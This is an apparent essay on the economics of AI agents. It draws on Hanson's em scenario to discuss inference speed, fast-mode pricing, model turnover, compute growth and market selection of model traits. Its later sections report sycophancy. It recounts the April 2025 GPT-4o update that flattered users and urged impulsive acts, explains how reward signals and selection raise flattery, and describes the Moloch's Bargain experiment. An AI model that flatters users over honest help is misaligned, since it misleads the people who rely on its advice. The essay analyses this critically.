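American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Labor Department also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs, and wage growth was weak. Yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). AI is only one possible cause of the weak hiring, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation.

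Layoff announcements are a more direct but less reliable sign of AI's effect. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers outside the technology industry increasingly linked their November cuts to automation. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) counts 75,321 announced cuts that month for all reasons, up 71% from October. Insurers announced more cuts than in any other month on record. But the total for the first eleven months of 2026 was 41% lower than a year earlier. Government, which made unusually large cuts in 2025, accounts for more than half of that fall. Technology companies, however, announced 16% more cuts than the year before.

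An employer who blames AI for layoffs may be replacing people with agents, cutting staff to pay for AI investment, or using AI as an excuse for cuts caused by falling sales. Layoff announcements also report only planned cuts, and they leave out firms that quietly stop hiring. Low unemployment doesn't rule out a wage ceiling. In Jackson and Kanik's model, workers who lose tasks to AI move to other tasks at lower pay, so wages fall while everyone remains employed.

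Pay for particular kinds of work would be a better test. If the ceiling binds, rates should fall fastest for tasks that agents complete reliably and clients can check easily, and hold steady for similar tasks where agents fail. Freelance marketplaces are a good place to look because clients there buy one project at a time. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Larger budgets for longer projects don't necessarily mean higher hourly pay, so these findings are compatible with a ceiling on pay for some tasks and growing demand for people on others.

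## What does it cost to make an AI worker faster?

Employers care how quickly a worker finishes a job as well as what the job costs. No salary makes a human employee think ten times faster, but an em's owner could buy that. Hanson estimated that the hardware cost of an em is proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times human speed. In symbols:

cost per hour = k × s

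Here s is the em's speed as a multiple of human speed, and k is the hourly cost of an em at human speed. An em at speed s costs ks an hour and does s hours of work in that time, so each hour of work costs k at any speed. If k is $5, an em at 1,000 times human speed costs $5,000 an hour and finishes an eight-hour day's work in 29 seconds, for $40. An em at human speed does the same work in eight hours, also for $40.

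The rule is plausible because brain cells work in parallel and respond slowly. Each takes about a thousandth of a second to react, while electronic circuits switch in billionths of a second. An engineer can speed up an em by giving each processor fewer cells to simulate, and can repeat this many times before circuit speed becomes the limit.

### A society with several speeds

If faster work costs no more, ems can run at whatever speed suits the job. Ems much slower than Hanson's typical 1,000 times human speed would see their jobs change mid-career, because the economy would be growing so fast. At 1,000 times human speed, two ems within 15 kilometres can meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay, so they can deal with others across a whole city. Managers and programmers would run faster than most ems, since a fast manager can coordinate more tasks and supervise more staff.

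Hanson also expected speeds to clump, with each clump about eight times as fast as the one below, for example at 125, 1,000 and 8,000 times human speed. Faster ems would have higher status, so the clumps would form a class system, and cities might have separate districts for different speeds. But he did not think speed would add much to economic growth, because under his rule running one em twice as fast costs the same as running two ems.

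### Why a language model has a top speed

Because a language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it, adding chips helps only if they can share the work on a single token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, worked out how far that can go. He starts with a model on one chip:

time per token = the larger of (p × N / B) and (2 × N × b / C)

The chip needs p × N / B seconds to read all the weights, which it must do for every token. Here N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, and B is the number of bytes the chip can read from its memory per second. The time for the arithmetic depends on C, the number of operations the chip can do per second, and b, the batch size, which is the number of answers it works on at once. The chip reads and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long each token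 takes.

Batching makes inference cheap. Once the chip has read a weight, it can use that weight for every answer in the batch. The optimal batch size is the one at which reading and arithmetic take equally long:

b* = p × C / (2 × B)

On Nvidia's H100 chip, b* is about 300. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion weights of two bytes each. If one H100 had enough memory to hold the model, it would need 42 milliseconds to read the weights, so each customer would get 24 tokens per second. Erdil assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. With 300 customers sharing the chip, a million tokens would cost about 8 cents. A customer using it alone would pay about $24 per million and get her tokens no faster. With more than 300 customers, everyone would get tokens more slowly at the same price per token, so Hanson's rule holds for speeds below 24 tokens per second.

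To go faster, the operator has to spread the weights over several chips, so that each reads only a part. But the chips must then exchange partial results several times in each layer of the network, and every exchange takes time. Erdil's formula becomes:

time per token = 2 × D × (√n − 1) + R / n

R is the time one chip would take to read all the weights, n is the number of chips, and D is the delay from one hop between chips, multiplied by the number of exchanges per token. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with four exchanges each. At a millionth of a second per hop, D is 0.32 milliseconds. With batches at the optimal size, the formula gives these results:

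| Chips | Time per token | Tokens per second | Cost per token, one chip = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 24 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 11.2 ms | 89 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 6.5 ms | 155 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 4.6 ms | 219 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 4.3 ms | 235 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 5.1 ms | 194 | 7.8 |

Hanson's rule is nearly right up to eight chips, with speed rising more than sixfold while the cost per token rises by about a fifth. Beyond 26 chips, the model slows down because the delays grow faster than the reading time shrinks. The top speed on this hardware is about 235 tokens per second, however much the customer pays. For large models in general, the cost per token at top speed is about three times the minimum, according to Erdil's simplified formula.

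Erdil warns that the factor of three is unrealistic, because the simplified version assumes that chips can exchange any amount of data at once. In practice, larger batches require more data exchange, so the operator has to shrink the batch to go fast, and fewer customers then share each reading of the weights. In his full model, a compressed version of Llama 3 70B can reach 189 tokens per second on 24 chips serving one customer. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $70 per million tokens. A more balanced set-up produces 107 tokens per second for 27 cents per million, so an increase in speed of about 80% multiplies the cost per token by about 260.

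The top speed depends on the model and the hardware. Erdil's rule of thumb is that a model with four times as many weights runs about half as fast, which roughly fits the speeds hosts achieved in 2024. Operators can partly overcome the one-token-at-a-time limit with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. This can double the speed at the same cost.

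Different chips can raise the limit much further. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times its standard speed. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports up to eight times standard speed for a stronger model on Nvidia's chips. At 750 tokens per second, a model writes about 560 words per second, more than 200 times as fast as a person talks. Writing speed is only a loose guide to speed of thought, but by this measure the fastest service is within a factor of five of Hanson's typical em. A language model starts out much faster than a brain, which leaves less room to speed it up.

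### What companies charge for speed

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell a fast mode. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes it as the same model in a faster configuration, with no change in capabilities. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed at twice the token price. At 2.5 times the speed, an agent costs five times as much per hour, because it writes 2.5 times as many tokens and each token costs twice as much, whereas Hanson's rule predicts an hourly cost only 2.5 times as high.

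The premium was much larger when Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Willison's *Claude* (2026) lists prices of $30 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, six times the standard rates. A half-price offer applied until 16 February. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) shows the same full prices in May.

| Fast mode, compared with the same model's standard service | Speed | Token price | Cost per hour of writing | Hanson's rule |
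|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.5× | 6× | 15× | 2.5× |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | up to 2.5× | 2× | up to 5× | up to 2.5× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 2.5× | 2× | up to 5× | up to 2.5× |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *Fast mode*. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens in standard mode, $100 in fast mode and $25 in batch processing, where customers submit many requests together and wait for the answers. A token from the same model therefore costs four times as much in fast mode as in a batch. If Hanson's rule held and markups were equal, all three prices would be the same.

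### How much of the premium is cost?

A company that charges twice as much for faster tokens may not be paying twice as much to produce them. In Erdil's simplified model, going from four chips to 16 makes Llama 3 70B about 2.5 times as fast and raises the cost per token by about 60%. Suppose Anthropic spends $20 on compute for each million standard tokens and sells them for $40. If fast mode raised that cost by 60% and doubled the price, a million tokens would cost $32 to produce and sell for $80. The gross margin would be 60%, compared with 50% in standard mode. If the cost instead tripled to $60, the margin would fall to 25%.

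The change in price suggests that markup was a large part of the early premium. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* quotes Anthropic's announcement that fast mode for that later model was "three times cheaper" than before, though the speed-up was still 2.5 times. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to run its models quickly, but it may also have charged a high price for the first version, which it called a research preview, because it had little capacity to sell.

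OpenAI's prices also seem to follow a convention more than they reflect cost. It charges exactly double for fast mode on GPT-6 Astra and all three sizes of GPT-5.6, although the cheapest of these models costs a fiftieth as much per token read as the most expensive. In Erdil's model, the cost of extra speed varies with a model's size and design, so if prices tracked cost, the same multiple for all four would be a surprising coincidence.

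Anthropic doubles the price of reading as well as writing, even though its documentation says the speed gain is mainly in writing. Reading may cost more on hardware Anthropic has set up for small batches, but customers in a hurry may also be willing to pay more. Some of them are paying for reliability. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises more consistent speed at peak demand and guarantees large customers more than 80 tokens per second from GPT-5.6 Sol.

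### When is extra speed worth buying?

An agent spends part of its time waiting for searches, programs, experiments and people, and a faster model does nothing to shorten those waits. Computer scientists call this constraint Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. For an agent:

total time = waiting time + writing time / speed-up

The agent that checks a company's loan agreements writes 500,000 tokens. This takes about two hours at 70 tokens per second, roughly the speed that a comparison in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) implies for Claude Fable 5. Suppose the agent also waits an hour for its tools. Fast mode, which writes 2.5 times as fast, cuts the writing to 48 minutes and the whole task from three hours to one hour and 48 minutes, so the task goes only 1.7 times as fast. A model that wrote 14 times as fast as the standard one would finish in about 69 minutes,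 and even an infinitely fast one would need an hour because it would still have to wait for the tools.

Fast mode would raise the bill for this task from $39.60 to $79.20, if the price of cached text also doubles. The customer would pay $33 for each hour saved, which is cheap if a lawyer is idle until the answer arrives. But if the agent also has to wait 12 hours overnight for a lawyer's approval, fast mode shortens the whole 15-hour job by only 8%, for the same extra $39.60.

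Both companies' advice fits this arithmetic. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and standard mode for long unsupervised runs. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises against using fast mode for large data-processing jobs, partly because they often don't need the speed. OpenAI's own engineers use Ultrafast to investigate failures while the system is still down. Its researchers used to start experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, but with Ultrafast they expect to fit several rounds into a working day. Engineers still decide what to deploy, so their judgement takes up a growing share of the time as the model gets faster.

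Erdil's estimate of how much customers value speed looks too high for this kind of work. He found that the speeds hosts offered in 2024 made sense if the value of a token rose with roughly the cube of its speed. By that measure, tokens at 2.5 times the speed would be worth about 15 times as much, and nearly everyone would buy fast mode at double the price. Value may rise that steeply when a person is watching the answer appear, but it can't when nobody will read an agent's results until morning.

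Ems would also have to wait for slow tools. To an em running at 1,000 times human speed, a one-second program seems to take 17 minutes. Hanson therefore expected em programmers to favour software that splits into parallel parts and to use much less software that has to run step by step. An em would have colleagues who thought as fast as it did, but the people who approve an AI agent's work think at human speed.

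### One fast agent or several ordinary ones?

A company that wants 2.5 times as much work per hour can buy fast mode and pay up to five times as much, or run 2.5 times as many ordinary instances and pay 2.5 times as much. The cost of increasing total output therefore follows Hanson's rule only if the company adds instances rather than speed. A company with a thousand supplier contracts to check has no reason to buy speed, because it can check each contract without finishing the others first. It can run all the checks at once, or submit them as a batch at half price.

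Extra instances are less help when each step depends on the result of the one before, as when an agent changes a program, tests it, and uses the failure to choose the next change. Many tasks are a mixture. Suppose that 90 of the 120 minutes of writing in the loan-agreement task go on separate agreements, and 30 on planning the work and drawing conclusions. Leaving aside the time spent waiting for tools, the choices are:

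| Set-up | Writing time | Token bill |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary agent | 120 minutes | $39.60 |
| One agent in fast mode | 48 minutes | $79.20 |
| Ordinary lead agent, ten ordinary subagents | 39 minutes | $39.60 |
| Lead agent in fast mode, ten ordinary subagents | 21 minutes | about $50 |

The last figure assumes that the lead agent accounts for a quarter of the bill. Both team bills leave out the cost of subagents rereading shared instructions and making coordination mistakes, which can be considerable. Even so, the company gets the most for its money by buying speed only for the steps that hold up everything else. Developers can do this in Anthropic's system for managed agents by setting each agent's speed separately.

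AI agents therefore have a counterpart to the fast managers Hanson predicted, but not to his speed classes. A fast em keeps its expensive hardware and the rank that goes with it, while a developer can run an agent in fast mode for one request and in standard mode for the next. Agents also don't need to run at the same speed to work together, because a slow agent can read a fast agent's messages later.

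## What happens when each model is soon replaced by a better one?

Hanson predicts that copying will gradually lower em wages to the cost of hardware, but wages will fall that far only if nothing better than the copies appears first. He thought nothing would, partly because ems have the ability of human brains, which people in his scenario can only tweak. He also guessed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, so ems would have no smarter rivals for a substantial period.

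Em skills would keep their value too. Hanson expected an em to stay competitive for up to a few centuries of its own experience, until its mind became too inflexible to keep up with younger ems. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience two centuries in 73 days, so the workforce would turn over quickly in calendar time. But the new ems would come from the same clans and be little better at the job than the old ones had been in their prime. Hanson thought the em economy would grow mainly by adding inputs, including more ems, and that innovation would still matter greatly, but less than it does now.

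An AI model can also lose its place within 73 days, but usually to a model that is clearly better and sometimes cheaper.

### Three models in five months

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic kept the base price the same for Fable 5.1 and cut the cost of rereading cached text by 75%. Fable 5.2 came out in November at a lower base price.

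| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Time until the next Fable | Earliest retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | 12 weeks | 9 June 2027 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 10 weeks | 1 September 2027 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | | 9 November 2027 |

In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, and Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%. On a test of scientific research with software tools, the score rose from 52.6% to 74.6%. A customer who still buys Fable 5.1 at its launch price pays more than they would for Fable 5.2 and gets a weaker model.

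List prices understate this change. They fell by a fifth between June and November, while the success rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose about 2.6-fold. If an attempt uses as many tokens as before, the tokens for one acceptable result now cost about 70% less.

A model can also lose customers to its developer's other products. Less than two months after Fable 5 appeared, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5, which was cheaper to run and better at many tasks, according to the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* in the newsletter The Batch.

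### How long an old model stays on sale

Developers keep older models available for a while so that customers can move their software to newer ones. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly one year, from August 2025 to August 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its general models. It will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after releasing it in August 2025, but it removed the model from ChatGPT, its consumer product, in February 2026.

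Some customers want the old model back. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, then restored it because some subscribers said they needed more time to switch models for tasks such as brainstorming creative ideas (OpenAI, 2026). It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, although developers can still buy it until January 2027.

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and it has promised to preserve the old weights, partly out of concern for model welfare. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and brings in $3 an hour running an old model or $6 running a new one. The old model covers its costs, but if enough customers want the new one, each hour spent running the old one earns the developer $3 less. An em risks losing its hardware this way only if a much more productive em wants it, and a settled population has few such ems.

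Specialised training is lost when the model is retired. OpenAI lets some customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data, but it shuts down the fine-tuned version on the same schedule as the base model. By contrast, an em who learned to negotiate ship leases could use that training for the rest of her career, and so could every later copy of her.

### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

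Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the price of a fixed level of performance falls. They calculated the price of running each model on a test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price any seller charged per token. They estimated that, among models that offered the best value when released, the price of a given score on tests of science questions and competition mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. They found a similar fall for software engineering, but that estimate is based on only 21 prices.

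To estimate how much of the fall came from better technology, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose sellers have less power to charge a markup, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. They attribute the remaining threefold improvement each year to algorithms, in which they include better training data and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). They assume that the cheapest host of an open-weight model sells at close to cost.

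In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues pointed out that competition can cut prices only until they reach the competitive level, whereas technical progress can keep lowering them. Only the cuts from competition resemble the fall in em wages in Hanson's formula, where pay drops towards a given hardware cost. Better algorithms and chips reduce the hardware cost of the work, and they account for most of the measured fall in prices.

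Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found an even faster decline: 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year, across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is four times the pace of DNA sequencing and six times that of computing. In their best-known example, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025 to score 75% on a PhD-level science exam. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the cost with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026 at $0.0004, roughly 725 times less. That is a fall of about 80-fold per year, far above Roodman's average, so the example is a poor guide to the general trend.

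Prices per token fall much more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into price tiers and estimated that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. A half-life of 1.10 years means a fall of 47% per year, and Roodman's measure shows the same fall in three months. Roodman holds performance constant but Du does not, and economy models in 2026 do far more per token than those in 2023. Du's tiers also have fixed price limits, so a model that becomes cheap enough drops into the tier below, which hides part of the decline.

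All the estimates of performance per dollar depend on tests. A small new model may match an old large one on a multiple-choice exam and still do worse on a week of legal work. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, not only those with the best value on the test, they found that prices fell about half as fast. They suggest that developers were aiming for other qualities, such as speed.

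### Why the newest model can still cost more

Du found no clear downward trend in the prices of flagship models. Whether a new model is cheaper can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) noted that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's strongest model on general sale. But it cost less than half as much as Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of similar strength that Anthropic had offered only to selected partners.

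Newer models also tend to be larger and to write more reasoning before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, even though reaching any given score became cheaper. About half of the measured progress on the science exam was associated with higher spending.

Costs therefore fall sharply for a company that checks the same kind of contract every year, but may rise for one that always buys the best model. The market seems to be splitting in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported in September that sellers were starting to price tokens like a commodity. It cited an analysis in which Citadel Securities distinguishes frontier AI, used mainly by a few technology-heavy firms, from the everyday AI that the rest of the economy uses. Hanson's prediction fits the everyday market better, because many sellers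 can supply year-old capabilities.

Developers of closed models do not have to abandon that market. Tabarrok argues that open-weight models threaten them less than people think, because the leading developers keep making each level of performance cheaper while also raising the top level. The data in *The Price of Progress* only partly support him. In November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium costs, and closed models led mainly where customers wanted the fewest errors.

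The leading model may not keep its lead for long either. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a reasoning model, R1, for $0.55. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost. R1 may also have been cheaper to run, but OpenAI could clearly no longer charge $15 for reasoning alone.

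### Recovering the cost of training in time

A developer has to earn back what it spent on training before customers move on. If sales are steady, the markup it needs, as a share of compute cost, is:

markup = T / (C × L)

Here T is the cost of training the model, C is the yearly compute cost of serving customers, and L is the number of years the model sells. Suppose training costs $2 billion and serving costs $5 billion a year.

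| Time on sale | Serving cost over that time | Markup needed | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $1.25 billion | 160% | 62% |
| 6 months | $2.5 billion | 80% | 44% |
| 1 year | $5 billion | 40% | 29% |
| 16 months | $6.7 billion | 30% | 23% |
| 5 years | $25 billion | 8% | 7% |

A model that sells for six months needs ten times the markup of the same model sold for five years. Anthropic's and OpenAI's gross margins in 2025 fall between those in the six-month and one-year rows, though the example's costs are invented. Official retirement dates overstate L, because most customers may leave long before the developer switches the model off.

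Such a markup can survive strong competition. If two developers with equally good models cut their prices to compute cost, neither recovers its $2 billion or has a commercial reason to train another model. Developers who foresee this will stay out of the market until the remaining ones can expect to cover their costs. The extra payoff m in Hanson's wage formula has the same purpose as this markup.

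If a rival releases a better model after two months, a developer must cut its price or lose customers, however much it spent on training. Investors may accept a loss on one model if others earn more than they cost, so the markup only has to cover training costs on average.

Du's data weakly suggest that training costs affect prices. Across 18 models, a 10% higher training cost went with a price about 4% higher, but the relationship is barely statistically significant. Models that cost more to train are also usually better, so customers may be paying for quality.

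The calculation also treats each model as a separate investment. Some of the data, code and knowledge behind Fable 5 presumably went into Fable 5.1 and 5.2. If one large training run supports three successive products, T is lower for each, and developers can replace models quickly without needing such high markups.

### How fast does the number of agents grow?

Hanson estimated that an em economy would double every few weeks, with its population growing as fast as factories could make hardware. He based this on how long today's factories take to reproduce their own mass and on the history of economic growth. He thought the em era might last only a year or two, but that is long enough for a dozen or more doublings, during which wages could fall a long way.

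The supply of hardware for AI agents grows more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. The number of agents can grow faster than computing power if each chip runs more of them. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that a chip's raw speed can greatly understate how much better it is at running models.

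The capacity to run agents grows 4.6-fold per year, so it doubles in about five and a half months. Anthropic released two new Fables in less time. A better model therefore replaces the current one on the hardware before capacity has doubled, whereas an em population would double many times before anything better came along.

Better algorithms further increase the number of agents that could run. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, 4.6 times the capacity could run nearly 14 times as many agents of that ability. This is an upper limit, because Li's figure may already include some of the same software improvements. Developers can also use the extra capacity for larger models that reason for longer. If each new agent needed five times as much capacity as an old one, developers could run slightly fewer agents than a year before. An em's owner has less choice,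 since a given brain at a given speed always needs about the same computation.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses expected shipments of the fast memory that limits chip production to estimate how many agents the hardware built from 2025 to 2027 could run. Running day and night, the best agents would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The estimates don't account for the quality of the work, and delays in building data centres could make the agents arrive later.

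So much capacity could push prices down in the way Hanson described. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold each year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Li and Bye calculate that the new hardware would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion at current prices, even if only a fifth of it served paying customers. Unless demand grows faster than it has so far, prices will have to fall or hardware will stand idle. According to Fortune, Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds issued to build data centres could be vulnerable if token prices are lower than expected.

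In another 2026 analysis, however, Epoch AI expects demand for tokens to outgrow supply soon, especially for agents with long contexts. This would raise the price of the best models and move ordinary users to smaller ones. Both forecasts could come true, with a shortage now and a glut once the new data centres open.

### Would prices settle if progress slowed?

Progress shows little sign of slowing. Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, more than the earlier trend predicted. But suppose models stopped improving, because research ran into difficulties or developers agreed to hold back.

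If the makers of open-weight models carried on, they might soon catch up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. If the lag is similar in other fields, anyone with the hardware could sell top-quality work within a year. Hosts would have no training costs to recover, and no better model would replace the one they host, so copying would then have time to bring the price down.

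A slowdown would have less effect if improvements had become more expensive. In the markup formula, T / L is what a developer spends on training per year. A developer that trains a $2 billion model every six months spends $4 billion a year, and so does one that trains a $20 billion model every five years. If serving customers costs $5 billion a year, both need a markup of 80%. The markup falls only if training becomes a smaller part of what developers spend, either because they cut back on training or because they sell more. If serving costs grew to $50 billion a year while training stayed at $4 billion, a markup of 8% would be enough.

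Even then, customers might pay more than they would in Hanson's economy, because the few companies that develop closed models could still avoid undercutting one another as long as no open-weight model was good enough to replace theirs. And if models stopped getting smarter but kept getting more efficient, the price could match the cost of compute and still keep falling. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a task that needs $12 of compute today would need $4 of compute next year, even if chip prices stayed the same.

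## Which traits does competition select for in AI models?

Falling wages would also change what kind of people ems are. Copies of the em lawyer who accepts the lowest pay would fill her profession, spreading her views about what makes a life worth living.

Hanson argued in 1994 that this process would reshape the whole workforce. Few productive people today would work for bare subsistence, so if the mix of values stayed the same, copying would stop long before wages fell that far. He expected the mix to change until the most common values were those of the few people willing to work for the least. He meant the least pay for each piece of work, so a fast worker could undercut a slower one who would accept less per hour.

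Lenders would speed this up. A lender who pays for a new em's hardware and wants the money back will look for capable people with what Hanson called "extreme and pliable values". Employers could also try to change an em's values, using the equivalent of drugs or even torture, and start again from a saved copy when an experiment failed. Hanson did not recommend this, and he suspected people vary enough to make it unnecessary.

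Shulman imagined a more systematic process, in which an owner could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the others. The owner could check loyalty as well as skill by putting copies through staged situations and inspecting their software. Shulman worried that if some change made ems more productive but also more likely to go mad or lose their old values, competition could force everyone to adopt it.

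In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the people who win this competition to be about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists. They would be smart, conscientious and agreeable, and would work perhaps 12 hours a day. They would also flatter their bosses more and criticise them less, as people who gain and keep power do now. Caplan thought selection would go further and produce ems more like robots.

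### Who selects the traits of a model?

An AI agent does not require a minimum wage, so falling prices do not select for models that will work for less. Developers train models to accept work from the start, because customers would not buy a model that refused ordinary tasks.

Competition influences how developers train models. Sales pay for the next model, and good benchmark scores attract customers and investors, so developers have reason to repeat whatever made the last model popular. Users can also shape the next version of a model more directly, through their ratings, without switching to a rival. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the developer updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct and another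 whether users like it.

Sales, ratings and benchmarks may reward different traits. Suppose a manager asks an agent to check a supplier contract she negotiated, and the contract makes her company liable for unlimited damages.

| Trait | What the agent does | When the manager can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Answers the questions she asked, in the form she wanted | Immediately |
| Helpfulness | Points out the liability clause, although she did not ask about it | Once she understands the risk |
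| Flattery | Praises her negotiating and tells her the contract is fine | She enjoys it immediately, and the harm may take years to appear |
| Productivity | Completes an accurate review at low cost | After somebody has checked the review |

If a user rates an answer right after reading it, flattery may score higher than helpfulness. Em employers would face the same problem, but Hanson expected clans to care about their reputations. He thought this would make ems focus on being useful and spend less effort on gaming their employers' evaluations.

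### Selection and retraining in one equation

Biologists use an equation named after George Price to separate two ways in which the average of a trait can change. For AI models, it can be written like this:

change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is a model's score on the trait, w is the factor by which its use grows, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the change in the model's score from one version to the next. E and Cov are the average and covariance, both weighted by each model's initial share of use. The first term measures selection among models, and is positive if the use of high-scoring models grows faster than the use of the rest. The second measures change between versions, which for AI is mostly retraining. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) notes that the equation contains nothing about genes and requires only some similarity between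 one version and the next.

Suppose two models each have half the market and score 0.2 and 0.6 on a test of flattery, so the average is 0.40. Use of the second model then grows by half while use of the first stays the same. Their shares become 40% and 60%, so selection has raised the average by 0.04, to 0.44. If both developers then retrain their models to score 0.2 lower, the average falls to 0.24. The models now score 0 and 0.4, so even if the second took the whole market, the average would only return to 0.40.

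Retraining can also make flattery more common. Suppose the first developer sees its rival growing and imitates it, raising its own model's score from 0.2 to 0.5. This raises the average by 0.12, from 0.44 to 0.56. Customers who changed models had already added 0.04. Both changes happened because customers liked flattery, so a large retraining term does not mean developers are free of market pressure.

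For ems, the second term is small, because a copy keeps its original's values and changes only as it ages or adjusts to hard circumstances. Selection causes most of the change in traits, and it slows down once copies of the most suitable people fill the workforce. Shulman's experiments would make the second term larger. For AI models, it can easily be the larger of the two, because developers replace their models several times a year and each time can change a trait in all the new instances they sell.

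### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was much too flattering, and it also confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

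According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

None of the tests that OpenAI ran before releasing the update measured flattery. The other tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company admitting that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

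In terms of the Price equation, nearly all of this was retraining. OpenAI trained users' tastes into the model, so nobody had to switch from a blunt model to a flattering one. The episode is weaker evidence of how much people like flattery. OpenAI gave no figures for users' preference, and it had changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for flattery and would block a release over a model's behaviour even if users seemed to like it.

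### Training models to win customers

An experiment can isolate the effect of pleasing an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o mini played all 20, each with a different personality.

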